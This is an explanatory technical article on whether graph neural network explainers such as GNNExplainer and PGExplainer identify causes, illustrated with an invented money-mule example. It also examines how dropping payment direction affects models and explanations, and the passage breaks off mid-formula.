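# Do graph explanation methods capture causes? Evidence from explainer studies and transaction networks

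## What does a graph explanation claim, and what would make it causal?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for network data, such as atoms joined by bonds, people joined by friendships, or bank accounts joined by payments. It scores nodes, edges or whole graphs by repeatedly combining each node's data with its neighbours' data. Researchers have trained GNNs to find fraud and money laundering because an illicit payment often looks ordinary on its own, and only the pattern across several payments reveals it.

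When a GNN rates an account 0.9 for laundering, an analyst has to decide what to do about the customer without knowing the reasons for the score. Explainers are methods meant to help by picking out certain edges, nodes or features as responsible for the model's prediction. On payment data, the output is typically a small highlighted piece of the network, called the explanatory subgraph. Many explainers are post-hoc, meaning that they work on a model after its training has finished.

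"Responsible" is a causal word, and it may not fit. In *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations* (June 2025), Sun, Li and Dong claimed that explainers "fail to capture true causal dependencies" when the graph no longer shows who paid whom. The following sections test that claim, but it could mean two different things. A small example helps to separate them.

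### Payments as a graph

Transaction data form a directed graph in which each account is a node and each payment is an edge from payer to payee. *Provably Powerful Graph Neural Networks for Directed Multigraphs* (Egressy, von Niederhäusern and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which every edge also carries an amount, a currency and a time. Two accounts can have several edges between them, since people often pay the same account more than once. For training, a label marks each account or payment as illicit or not.

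Laundered money tends to form certain shapes in such a graph. Many accounts pay into one (fan-in), one account pays out to many (fan-out), or the money travels in a circle (cycle). In their paper on *Tide*, a generator of artificial laundering data, van den Beukel and Rožanec (2026) describe these and other patterns as hard to detect one transaction at a time. The shapes alone prove little, since a payroll is also a fan-out and a charity appeal is also a fan-in. Egressy and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns "also appear extensively amongst perfectly innocent transactions".

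In this invented example, a victim V believes a false story and pays account M1. M1 pays M2, and M2 pays X, where the trail ends. The holders of M1 and M2 are money mules, people who move the proceeds of crime through their own accounts on behalf of criminals. Both mules also make small purchases at an ordinary shop S. The bank's records therefore contain one chain, V → M1 → M2 → X, and two side edges, M1 → S and M2 → S.

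A controller, H, told V the false story, recruited both mules and tells them when to pay and whom. H meets recruits on the pavement outside the shop, S, and they buy a drink or a snack there when they come. H has no account at the bank and appears nowhere in the data.

That last detail is realistic. *Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK Home Office, collected details of 251 muling activities from 99 people who had taken part. Someone the participant knew, online or offline, requested about 80% of the activities, and 18% began by word of mouth. The sample was not representative, so the percentages are only a guide, but former mules also described in interviews being approached by colleagues, partners and friends. A bank's payment records would not show a request made over coffee.

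### How a neighbour's data reach a score

Most GNNs work by message passing. Egressy and colleagues break it into three steps: each node sends its current state to its neighbours, each node pools the messages that come in, and each node updates its own state from the pool and from what it held before. If *h*(*v*) is the state of node *v*, one round is

*a*(*v*) = Aggregate{ *h*(*u*) : *u* is a neighbour of *v* }

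new *h*(*v*) = Update( *h*(*v*), *a*(*v*) )

One round brings in data from one step away, two rounds from two steps away, and so on. A prediction's receptive field is the part of the graph that can influence it.

In the basic version for directed graphs, messages travel only from payer to payee, so M1's score could depend on V's data but not on the shop's. Egressy and colleagues add a second set of messages from payee to payer, and other models ignore direction. The example assumes one of these two approaches. After two rounds, M1's score can depend on V, M2 and S, which are one step away, and on X and the shop's other customers, which are two steps away.

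The paper that introduced one widely used explainer, *GNNExplainer* (2019), starts from exactly this fact. The neighbourhood and the trained model between them fully determine the score, so an explanation has no need to look anywhere else. What GNNExplainer returns is a small subgraph of that neighbourhood, together with a short list of node features. Sun and colleagues write the goal as a formula:

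maximize MI( *Y*, (*G*ₛ, *X*ₛ) ), with at most *k* nodes in *G*ₛ

Here *Y* is the model's output, *G*ₛ is the explanatory subgraph and *X*ₛ holds the features of its nodes. MI stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It has no sign, and *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) points out that the resulting weights leave it unclear whether an edge counted for or against the verdict.

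An explainer of this kind can select only from the graph it receives. H is not in that graph, so the explainer cannot highlight it.

### Three readings of one highlighted link

Suppose the model flags M1, and the explainer highlights the edge M1 → S. What has the analyst learned?

The explanation may claim only that the link varies with the verdict, so that accounts that pay this shop tend to get high scores. This is association, the bottom level of the three-level hierarchy in Pearl's (2018) *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*. His example is that a shopper who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Past records are enough to establish an association.

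The analyst may instead read the link as a cause of the prediction, meaning that changing M1 → S would change the model's output. That is a claim about an intervention, in which someone changes something and observes the result, rather than only observing what happens on its own. Pearl's example is a shop that doubles its price. The owner cannot predict the effect from old sales figures, because customers may respond to the new price in ways they had no reason to before. Intervening on a trained model is easy, because anyone with access can delete the edge, run the model again and compare the two scores.

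On the most ambitious reading, the link is a cause of the outcome, so changing it in the world would change whether the fraud happens. The link in the example is not a cause in this sense. If the bank had blocked M1's card at the shop, H would have met M1 elsewhere, the transfers would have gone ahead, and V would still have lost the money.

This last question is counterfactual because it is about how a particular past event would have gone under different conditions. Pearl puts counterfactuals at the top of the hierarchy, above interventions. We cannot answer questions about interventions from observational data alone, "regardless of how big the data". We also cannot answer counterfactual questions from experiments alone, because nobody can go back and treat the same person differently.

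Sun and colleagues' criticism could apply to either kind of cause. Their formula concerns the model's output, so a missed "causal dependency" would be a missed cause of the prediction. But their motivating example is an investigator who traces illicit money from a flagged account and cares about causes in the world.

### Why the shop looks guilty

The shop edges are correlated with fraud because of a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together even though neither causes the other. The confounder here is H's recruiting, which brings people to the shop and also gets them to move stolen money.

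The effect can be strong. Suppose the bank has 10,000 account holders and H has recruited 50 of them, including M1 and M2. All 50 move stolen money, and nobody else does. If 40 of these mules and 160 ordinary customers buy things at S, then 20% of the shop's 200 customers are mules. Among the other 9,800 account holders, only 10 are mules, or about 0.1%. A customer of the shop is therefore nearly 200 times as likely to be a mule as any other account holder, and a model trained on these records is likely to use purchases at S to predict who is a mule.

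What would happen if everyone had to shop at S, or nobody could? Pearl gives the formula for a case in which a third variable *Z* affects both *X* and *Y* and nothing else does:

P( *Y* | do(*X*) ) = Σ P( *Y* | *X*, *Z* ) P( *Z* ), summed over the values of *Z*

The notation do(*X*) means that somebody sets *X* rather than just observes it. Let *X* be shopping at S, *Y* be moving stolen money and *Z* be recruitment by H. Recruits make up 0.5% of account holders. All of them move stolen money wherever they shop, and nobody else does. The probability of *Y* is therefore 1 × 0.005 + 0 × 0.995, or 0.5%, whether people are made to shop at S or kept from it, so the enormous observed difference between those who shop there and those who don't disappears. The bank could not calculate this, however, because its data don't record *Z*.

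The calculation above is correct only if H's recruiting caused both the purchases and the transfers. Suppose instead that the mules were already regulars at the shop, and H picked them because they were there. Shopping would then be a step towards the fraud, and closing the shop might have prevented some of it. Jiang, Liu and Xiong (2023), in *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality*, call the first arrangement a fork, with recruiting as a confounder, and the second a chain, with recruiting as a mediator. Under the chain, the calculation would give the wrong answer because it holds recruiting fixed, and recruiting is the step by which shopping leads to muling. The payment records could be identical in both cases. A randomized trial would distinguish them, but a bank would not randomly assign customers to meet a recruiter.

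The example stipulates the fork, and the outcome is that V loses the money and it reaches X. The facts then sort as follows.

| Fact | In the bank's records? | Goes with fraud? | Would preventing it have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H deceives V and directs the mules | No | Yes | Yes |
| V → M1 | Yes | Yes | Yes: this payment is V's loss |
| M1 → M2 and M2 → X | Yes | Yes | In part: the money would not have reached X by this route, but V had already paid |
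| M1 → S and M2 → S | Yes | Yes | No |

The table has no column for the model's prediction because that depends on the model. One GNN may rely on the chain of transfers, another on the shop. If a GNN relies on the shop, then M1 → S is a cause of its prediction, and an explainer that highlights it is correct. But it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the shop took part in the crime.

### From the model to the world

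Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this problem does not fade as models and explainers improve. Researchers check a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happened, and they check an explanation by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison tests how the world produces the outcome, so even perfect results on both would leave that question open. Oh and Jin's argument is philosophical, with no experiment, and concerns scientific models, but it extends fairly easily to the shop. Even if the GNN classified all 10,000 accounts correctly and the explainer reported exactly what the GNN used, the shop would still be innocent.

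Explanations still have a more modest use as a source of hypotheses that other evidence can support or refute. A correlate can be an excellent lead if somebody follows it up. For example, an investigator who notices that two flagged accounts both pay the same small shop might watch the shop and find H.

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME, two popular explainers for tabular data. About 42.5% of the studies treated the explanations as evidence about the data as well as the model. Wang and colleagues then ran both explainers on simulated data with known relationships to check whether the explanations got the direction and relative strength of each effect right. On average they often did, but some were badly wrong even when the model was accurate, mainly because the features were correlated.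 These results come from tables and do not transfer directly to graphs, but a mule's purchases and transfers are also correlated inputs.

*Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Interbank Contagion Surveillance* (2026) is a more careful example. It reports an intervention on several fraud models. Replacing the ten highest-ranked of 445 data columns removed about 56% of the effect on the fraud score in XGBoost, a model built from decision trees, and 38% in an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. That is good evidence about causes of the prediction, and the paper claims no more than that: "This describes the model; it is not evidence that those columns cause fraud."

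PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.explain*, a toolkit for explaining GNNs, lets the user choose between explaining the "model" and explaining the "phenomenon", a distinction it takes from *GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for evaluating explainers. The choice only changes the explainer's target, which is the model's own output for "model" and the true label in the dataset for "phenomenon". Explaining the "phenomenon" may sound like finding the causes of the outcome, but neither setting tests what happens when something in the world changes. The shop edge also helps to predict the true label, so it can rank highest under either setting.

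### How researchers grade explanations

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used. Plausibility is how well it matches what people expect to see; *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, measures it by closeness to human rationales. An explanation can have one without the other. If the model relied on the shop, the edge M1 → S is the faithful explanation, but an anti-laundering officer would find the chain of transfers convincing instead.

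The most common measure of faithfulness is fidelity, which has two parts. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) defines Fid+ as the fall in the model's confidence when the explanatory subgraph is removed, so a high value is good. It defines Fid− as the fall when only that subgraph is kept, so a low value is good. Sun and colleagues use the label Fid− for what Yuan and colleagues call Fid+, so scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same formula.

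To measure overlap with a known answer, researchers build a dataset around a planted pattern and count how much of it the explainer recovers. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a comparative study that scores plausibility this way, notes that the measure needs a benchmark with a definable right answer and depends entirely on that definition. Yuan and colleagues add that a planted pattern only approximates the truth, because nobody knows whether the GNN used it.

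Suppose a model gives M1 a score of 0.90. The score drops to 0.40 without the shop edge and is 0.85 with the shop edge alone, so Fid+ is 0.50 and Fid− is 0.05. The score is 0.75 without the chain of transfers and 0.60 with the chain alone, so Fid+ is 0.15 and Fid− is 0.30. The shop edge does better on both fidelity measures, but the chain does better on overlap with the laundering scheme, which it matches edge for edge. Neither fidelity nor overlap can give credit for finding H, because both only compare sets of recorded payments.

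## How do the standard explainers choose edges, and why can their choice follow a correlation?

An explainer cannot try every possible subgraph. Just 30 payments in an account's receptive field can form more than a billion combinations. The standard explainers score each edge instead. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer learn a weight for every edge. Gradient methods calculate how much a small change in each edge would change the output, and attention methods use weights that some GNNs already contain.

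### GNNExplainer, step by step

*GNNExplainer* begins with mutual information, written as a difference between two uncertainties:

MI( *Y*, (*G*ₛ, *X*ₛ) ) = H( *Y* ) − H( *Y* | *G* = *G*ₛ, *X* = *X*ₛ )

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is constant because the model is already trained, so the task is to make the second term small by finding a small subgraph on which the model is nearly certain. To explain why the model gave a particular label, the paper instead uses a simpler quantity, −log *P*(label), where *P* is the probability of that label when the model runs on the subgraph. This is 0 if the model is certain of the label and grows as its confidence falls.

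That still leaves a billion subgraphs. GNNExplainer gets round this by letting an edge be partly present. Every edge has a mask value between 0 and 1, which multiplies the edge before the model runs, so a value of 0.5 roughly halves the edge's strength. Because mask values can change smoothly, calculus can improve them a little at a time. In common implementations, the quantity to minimize is

loss = −log *P*(label | masked graph) + α × (sum of mask values) + β × (entropy of mask values)

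The α term penalizes size by adding the same amount for every edge that stays in. The β term is largest when mask values are near 0.5, so it pushes them towards 0 or 1.

The program starts with random mask values, calculates which direction to move each one to reduce the loss, takes a small step and repeats, often for about 100 steps. This is gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, but here it changes only the mask and leaves the GNN's weights fixed. GNNExplainer then drops the edges with low mask values, and the remaining edges form the explanatory subgraph. A second mask can select node features in the same way.

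The user still has to choose the size of the explanation. In the paper's tests, the size limit was the size of the planted pattern where there was one, and ten on real data. An analyst has no such guide, since nobody knows in advance how many payments a laundering scheme contains.

### The shop in numbers

Suppose the bank's model scores the second mule, M2, with the formula

score = logistic( −2 + 2*a* + 3*s* )

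where *a* is 1 if the graph contains the transfer M1 → M2 and 0 if it doesn't, and *s* does the same for the purchase M2 → S. The logistic function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. M2's payment to X has no effect on this score. With both links present, the score is logistic(3), or 0.953, and the bank flags M2, correctly.

| Link | Score without it | Score with it alone | Fid+ | Fid− |
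|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2 → S (shop) | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.453 | 0.222 |
| M1 → M2 (transfer) | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.222 | 0.453 |

The shop link does better on both measures. Removing it costs the model more confidence, and keeping it alone preserves more.

GNNExplainer would also favor the shop link over the transfer, because raising either mask value lowers the loss, but raising *s* lowers it faster. Leaving aside the entropy term, a small size penalty such as α = 0.005 would keep both links and drop the payment to X, while a large one such as α = 0.6 would keep only the shop link. No value of α would keep the transfer but drop the shop link.

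So the explanation correctly identifies the snack purchase as the edge the model relied on, but that purchase had no part in the crime. V's stolen money moved through the transfer.

A model could easily end up with weights like these. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) considers graphs in which one subgraph determines the label and another only correlates with it. It notes that the correlated subgraph is often easier to learn, and that GNNs tend to rely on it. In the bank's records, the odds of muling are far higher for accounts with a purchase at S. That purchase is a single edge to a well-known node, while laundering transfers look much like rent payments.

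### How close is GNNExplainer to a simple gradient?

A gradient score is the rate at which the model's output changes as an edge's weight changes, measured on the full graph. In the example, the gradient scores before the logistic function are 2 for the transfer and 3 for the shop. After it, they shrink to about 0.09 and 0.14, because the output of 0.953 is close to its maximum and small changes in the weights barely affect it. Removing the transfer link lowers the output by 0.22, and removing the shop link lowers it by 0.45. The GNNExplainer paper cites this flattening near the maximum, called saturation, as a weakness of gradient methods. It reports that its own method recovered planted patterns 17.1% more accurately on average than the alternatives, which included gradients.

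The two methods are more closely related than that contest suggests. In *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025) proved that the best mask value for an edge is 1 if raising its weight from 0 to 1 always increases the support for the label, and 0 if raising it always decreases the support. GNNExplainer therefore tends to follow the sign of the gradient and ignore its size. The penalties do not change this much. The size penalty gives every edge the same small push downwards, which is enough to remove edges that make no difference, and the entropy penalty mostly speeds up movement in the direction of the first step.

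He and colleagues compared GNNExplainer's masks with a crude rule, "keep every edge with a positive gradient". They trained a one-layer GNN to predict whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours, using graphs of 2,000 nodes with ten red, ten blue and the rest grey. The masks matched the rule almost exactly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 would be a perfect match). On a harder task with a four-layer network, the similarity was 0.85.

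This helps with a problem that *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* raised, which is that the weights do not show whether an edge counted for or against a verdict. Suppose M2 also received a monthly salary, and the salary lowered the fraud score. GNNExplainer would push that edge's weight to 0, so the edge would look irrelevant. But an analyst could run GNNExplainer again with "innocent" as the target label, and the salary should then appear. In the red-and-blue experiment, subtracting the second run's mask from the first's recovered the signed gradients with a similarity of 0.974.

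The proof treats edges only one at a time, and the theory mostly concerns linear networks with two classes. The condition that a gradient never changes sign held for most edges when the model classified nodes, which is the bank's task, but failed for almost all edges when the model classified whole graphs.

### PGExplainer and attention

GNNExplainer has to learn a new mask for each account, which is slow for a bank with thousands of alerts. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced PGExplainer, which trains one small neural network to produce masks for all accounts. For each edge, this network takes the GNN's internal states for the edge's two endpoints and the target node, and returns a number ω. A high ω means the edge probably belongs in the explanation.

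Training works by sampling. For each edge PGExplainer draws a random number ε between 0 and 1 and calculates a mask value:

mask = logistic( ( log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω ) / τ )

The temperature τ controls how close the values come to 0 or 1. PGExplainer runs the masked graph through the frozen GNN and adjusts its own network so that the resulting prediction matches the original. After training, it can explain a new account in one pass. In tests by Luo and colleagues, it ran up to 108 times as fast as GNNExplainer and recovered planted patterns better on every dataset.

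PGExplainer maximises the same mutual information, so its shared network can still select purchases at shop S. If those purchases raise the score for many customers, PGExplainer would probably learn to highlight them everywhere, and the consistency might make the mistake more convincing. Luo and colleagues also describe an optional penalty that favours edges sharing a node, on the grounds that the deciding pattern is often connected, but they left it out of their main experiments. On payment data, this penalty could produce tidier chains of transfers whether or not the model used the whole chain.

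Some GNNs calculate attention scores, which set how much weight each node gives to each neighbour's message. The weights for each node add up to 1. Researchers usually average an edge's weights over all layers and treat the result as its importance. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, showed why this average misleads. In their two-layer example, one edge into the target node has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second, so its average is 0.575. But the first-layer message has to pass through the second layer before it can affect the prediction, and it keeps only a quarter of its strength there. Adding up the routes gives 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475.

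The correction also lets an edge's score depend on the target node. The GNNExplainer paper criticized attention because an edge has the same weights whichever node's prediction is being explained, even though the edge may matter for only some nodes. Shin and colleagues' version counts only routes that end at the target, and it beat the plain average on both faithfulness and recovery of known patterns. But an attention weight measures how much of a message gets through, and even a large share of an uninformative message may not affect the prediction.

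### Is "correlational" the right word?

Sun and colleagues complain that explainers miss causes. This might seem to follow from the explainers' objective, mutual information. In ordinary statistics, mutual information measures correlation, because statisticians estimate it from records of what happened together.

GNNExplainer does something else. It changes the graph, runs the model on the changed graph and uses the result, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense. Confounding is not a problem here, because the model computes its output from its input and nothing else. H's recruiting influenced the weights during training, but it cannot reach in and alter the score while the explainer is deleting edges. For a frozen model, then, observing an input and setting it come to the same thing:

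*P*( *Y* | *G* = *g* ) = *P*( *Y* | do(*G* = *g*) )

The shop link does cause M2's high score. The correlation entered during training, when the model gave the shop a weight of 3. "Correlational" therefore describes what the model learned, but it poorly describes how GNNExplainer works. The same is true of PGExplainer and of gradients, since a gradient measures the effect of a very small intervention. Raw attention scores are the exception because they are obtained without changing anything.

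The intervention needs a precise definition, though. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) distinguish deleting an edge, after which the model recalculates everything that depends on the graph's structure, from silencing only the message that the edge carries. Suppose a model averages the messages from M2's three neighbours, which are 3 from M1, 0 from X and 6 from the shop. The average is 3. Deleting the shop's edge leaves two neighbours and an average of 1.5. Silencing the shop's message keeps all three neighbours but counts that message as 0, so the average is 1.

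Di Mauro and colleagues proved that the two operations are equivalent for models that add up messages with fixed weights. For models that adjust weights by the number of neighbours or by attention, they ranked edges using each operation and then tested both rankings under both. In nine of 11 combinations of dataset and model, each ranking scored better under the operation that produced it. Neither operation is correct in general. The question "What if M2 had never shopped at S?" is closer to deletion, but with either operation the answer is about the model. Di Mauro and colleagues warn that a large effect does not by itself establish "a causal effect in the data-generating process".

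### Edges that stand in for one another

Removing edges one at a time can fail badly even at finding causes of the prediction. The table adds two models that also give M2 a score of 0.953.

| Model | Both links | No shop link | No transfer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links add up: logistic( −2 + 2*a* + 3*s* ) | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.119 |
| Either is enough: logistic( −2 + 5 × the larger of *a* and *s* ) | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.119 |
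| Both needed: logistic( −2 + 5 × *a* × *s* ) | 0.953 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.119 |

In the second model, removing either link alone doesn't change the score, so someone testing one link at a time would conclude that neither matters. Removing both lowers the score by 0.83. GNNExplainer would keep one link and drop the other to make the explanation smaller, and which one it kept would depend on the random starting values. Like PGExplainer, it treats the mask as separate probabilities, one per edge, so it can't represent "one or the other".

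Similar effects occur inside language models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied a group of components in GPT-2 small, an early language model, that includes main components and their backups. It reports that disabling the three main components together reduced the model's margin on a test task by only 0.28, from 2.57. Disabling the backups as well reduced it by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 that the eleven components' separate effects add up to. These are components of a model, not edges in its input, but in both cases the effect of removing several together can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

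Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, remove whole pieces of a graph because scoring each edge separately can miss the meaning of a group of edges, such as the nitro group in a molecule. Their method, SeeExplainer, picks the nodes with the most connections as centres, assigns the remaining nodes to them, and splits the resulting clusters further according to how densely connected they are. It then removes each cluster, and each edge between clusters, and keeps those whose removal has a larger effect than removing an average single edge.

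Chen and colleagues call edges synergistic when their joint contribution exceeds the sum of their separate ones. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) uses "synergy" for features that are weak individually but strong in combination, and "redundancy" for features that matter in isolation but duplicate each other. Chen and colleagues' term can mislead when contributions are measured by removal, because a joint effect larger than the sum then indicates redundancy. In the second model above, the separate drops are 0 and 0 and the joint drop is 0.83. In the third, where the links need each other, the separate drops add up to 1.67, twice the joint drop. Removing edges in groups is therefore useful when they are redundant.

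On MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, SeeExplainer scored 64.2 on a combined measure (Fid+ minus Fid−, in percentage points), against 18.3 for PGExplainer and 1.1 for GNNExplainer. Without the clusters, its score fell to 11.5. Some of its lead may come from subgraph size, because SeeExplainer returns the same subgraph at every size setting, while the other methods had to meet fixed limits. SeeExplainer could also be poorly suited to payment networks. It would choose a well-connected node, such as a shop with 200 customers, as a centre, so it might score the shop and its customers as one unit and split up the chain of transfers.

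### Unfamiliar graphs and unstable answers

A model's output on a masked graph is informative only if the model behaves sensibly on such graphs. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) points out that a GNN trained on nodes with many neighbours may become unstable when some nodes have very few. If every account in the bank's training data had dozens of payments, training did not determine how the model should score an account with one. Soft masks produce even less realistic graphs, because they can include half of a payment. Unfamiliar graphs also affect fidelity tests, which remove edges in the same way.

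The 2020 paper that introduced GraphMask reports a related failure in GNNExplainer. In a test with coloured edges, GNNExplainer kept a single edge that was enough to reproduce the prediction but did not reflect how the model had originally made it. It is easier to find edges that can reproduce a prediction than to find the ones the model actually used. GraphMask tries to prevent this failure by learning one rule for many predictions, much as PGExplainer does.

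GNNExplainer's derivation assumes that the loss it optimises is convex. The paper acknowledges that this does not hold for neural networks, but reports that the method usually found good explanations anyway. Di Mauro and colleagues later restarted GNNExplainer on the same graphs and often got weakly correlated rankings. A separate pilot ran for up to 1,600 rounds of optimisation without establishing that the rankings had settled. If two runs on the same account highlight different payments, an analyst should not rely heavily on either.

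Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, compared seven explainers with random choices on nine real datasets. They kept the top quarter of edges or features and measured how far the model's predictions moved, both for the original node and for slightly altered copies of it. On a graph of people who might default on credit, the error was 0.021 for GNNExplainer, 0.028 for PGExplainer and 0.020 for random edges. These small errors suggest that edges mattered little to that model, so an explainer would have little to find. On a large citation network, the errors were much bigger, but GNNExplainer still scored 0.430 against 0.431 for random edges, while PGExplainer did better at 0.338. GNNExplainer may have done no better than chance partly because many edges carried the same evidence, in which case a random quarter of them may work as well as a careful selection.

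### When the model has learned the transfers

The shop explanation can arise without any of these failures. In the first model, nothing substitutes for anything else, the optimisation is easy and the removal scores are exact, but the shop still ranks first.

Suppose the bank retrains its model on data from many cities. Mules elsewhere don't share a favourite shop, but they do pass money on, so the new formula is logistic( −2 + 4*a* + *s* ). M2's score is still 0.953, but removing the transfer now reduces it to 0.269, while removing the shop reduces it to 0.881. The same explainer with the same settings would rank the transfer first and give the analyst a link that helped move the stolen money. The explanation improved only because the training data changed. The analyst can tell that this link is part of the crime only because she already knows how laundering works.

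## What does an explanation lose when the direction of payments is dropped?

An analyst recognises V → M1 → M2 → X as a laundering chain partly by its arrows, which show that V lost the money and X received it. Many GNNs never receive this information because researchers often replace every one-way payment with a two-way link before training, which is called symmetrization. Sun and colleagues blame this step for explanations that miss causes.

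The usual way to store a graph is an adjacency matrix, *A*, with a row and a column for every account. The entry in M1's row and M2's column is 1 if M1 paid M2, and 0 otherwise. Swapping rows and columns gives the transpose, *A*ᵀ, in which every payment runs backwards. Symmetrization adds the two:

*A*ᵘ = *A* + *A*ᵀ

In *A*ᵘ, the entries for (M1, M2) and (M2, M1) are both 1, so the matrix shows that the two accounts dealt with each other, but not who paid.

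### Different schemes, same graph

Suppose three accounts, a, b and c, each have one payment to or from an account M.

| Payments | Links after symmetrization |
|---|---|
| a → M, b → M, c → M (fan-in) | a – M, b – M, c – M |
| M → a, M → b, M → c (fan-out) | a – M, b – M, c – M |
| V → M1 → M2 → X | V – M1 – M2 – X |
| X → M2 → M1 → V | V – M1 – M2 – X |
| a → b, b → c, c → a (cycle) | a – b, b – c, a – c |
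| a → b, b → c, a → c (no cycle) | a – b, b – c, a – c |

Three links could represent eight sets of one-way payments, because each link has two possible directions. If a GNN receives only the links, without their directions, M gets the same score whether it collected stolen money from three victims or paid wages to three employees.

Other data can show direction when the links don't. If each account's features include the totals it sent and received, they show that M only received money in the fan-in and only sent it in the fan-out. Similarly, *MagNet* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2021) gave each node its numbers of incoming and outgoing edges in link-prediction tests, so that every model could learn something about direction. Totals are less useful in a busy network. If M1 received £1,000 from one neighbour and sent £1,000 to another, and both neighbours also send and receive plenty of money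 elsewhere, the totals don't show which neighbour paid M1, but marking each link as "sent" or "received" would.

The bank still has the directions on record. If an explainer highlights a – M, b – M and c – M, the analyst can look up the three payments and add the arrows. The picture may then look like a fan-in, and she might assume that the model detected one, even though it would have given a payroll the same score. Restoring the arrows therefore makes the explanation more plausible but not more faithful to the model.

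### Why GNNs came to ignore direction

Much of the habit goes back to the graph convolutional network (GCN), one of the most widely used GNNs. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, derived it from spectral graph theory. That theory treats the values on the nodes as a signal and splits it into parts that vary slowly or quickly across the graph, much as a sound splits into low and high notes. The parts come from the eigenvectors of a matrix called the Laplacian:

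*L* = *I* − *D*^(−1/2) *A* *D*^(−1/2)

Here *I* is the identity matrix and *D* holds each node's number of links. If *A* is symmetric, so is *L*, which then has real eigenvalues and a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors, as the theory requires. If *A* is directed, *L* may not have these properties.

Kipf and Welling then simplified the method until it no longer needed eigenvectors. In the final version, each node takes a weighted sum of its own values and its neighbours'. The link between nodes *i* and *j* has a weight of 1/√(*d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ), where *d*ᵢ is the number of links node *i* has, including one to itself. This rule also works on a directed matrix. The restriction to undirected graphs came from the derivation, and Kipf and Welling listed it as a limitation. They noted that adding nodes to represent the directed edges would get around it.

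Few people had much reason to keep link direction, because symmetrization worked well on the standard tests. Rossi, Charpentier and colleagues (2023), in *Edge Directionality Improves Learning on Heterophilic Graphs*, explain that most early benchmarks were homophilic, meaning that neighbours tend to share a label. In a citation network, a machine-learning paper mostly cites and is cited by other machine-learning papers, so the direction of a citation adds little. When Zhang and colleagues ran a GCN on Cora-ML, a citation network, it classified 82.0% of papers correctly with symmetrized links and 72.6% with one-way links. The one-way version probably did worse because it used only some of each paper's neighbours.

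Making directed graphs undirected became so routine that, according to Rossi and colleagues, PyTorch Geometric did it to some datasets on loading and offered no way to get the originals. They also name detecting fraudsters on e-commerce networks as a task where neighbours often have different labels. If payment networks are similar, the results from citation networks are a poor guide to them.

### Models that keep direction

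The simplest remedy is to pool the messages from payers and payees separately. Rossi and colleagues call this Dir-GNN:

new *h*(*v*) = Update( *h*(*v*), pooled messages from payers, pooled messages from payees )

The separation matters more after two rounds. From M1, following payments forwards twice leads through M2 to X, where the money went, while going forwards to the shop and then backwards leads to the shop's other customers. Dir-GNN can weight these two groups differently, but a symmetrized model mixes them. Rossi and colleagues found that adding direction to popular GNNs brought average gains of 10% to 15% on benchmarks where neighbours tend to have different labels, but hardly changed performance where neighbours tend to share a label.

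Other researchers kept the spectral theory and looked for a symmetric matrix whose weights depend on direction. *Spectral-based Graph Convolutional Network for Directed Graphs* (2019) does this with a random walk. Its directed Laplacian uses the long-run share of time that a walker following the arrows would spend at each node. The method requires a path in each direction between every pair of nodes. Payment networks rarely meet that condition. For example, a walker who follows the stolen money to X can't leave.

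Tong, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Digraph Inception Convolutional Networks*, solved this by letting the walker jump. At every step there is a small probability, α, of moving to an extra node, and from there to a node chosen at random. Their GNN then uses the matrix

½ ( *Π*^(1/2) *P* *Π*^(−1/2) + *Π*^(−1/2) *P*ᵀ *Π*^(1/2) )

where *P* holds the probabilities of following each arrow and *Π* the long-run shares of time. This matrix is itself symmetric, so each link has the same weight both ways, and direction survives only in the size of the weights. With α = 0.1, each link in the three-payment fan-in gets a weight of 0.057, and each link in the fan-out gets 0.040. M's weight on its own data is 1 in the fan-in and 0.25 in the fan-out. The GNN can therefore distinguish the two shapes, although no single entry points from payer to payee. Tong and colleagues proved that the result approaches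 an ordinary symmetrized matrix as α approaches 1.

Zhang and colleagues used complex numbers instead, in what is known as a magnetic Laplacian. For a one-way payment from *u* to *v*, the two entries are

*H*(*u*, *v*) = ½ *e*^(2π*iq*) and *H*(*v*, *u*) = ½ *e*^(−2π*iq*)

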